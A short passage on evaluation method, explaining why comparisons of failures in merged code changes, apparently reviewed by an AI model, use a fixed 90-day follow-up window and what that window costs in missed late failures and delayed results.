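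All of these comparisons need a fixed follow-up period, so that changes from June and September have the same time to fail. With a 90-day period, the team counts only failures within 90 days of each merge and leaves out changes merged less than 90 days ago. This removes the distortion from growth, but it misses failures that appear later. A team that merged its last trial change on 30 September would also have to wait until 29 December for the full result, and by then it may have replaced the model that reviewed the code.
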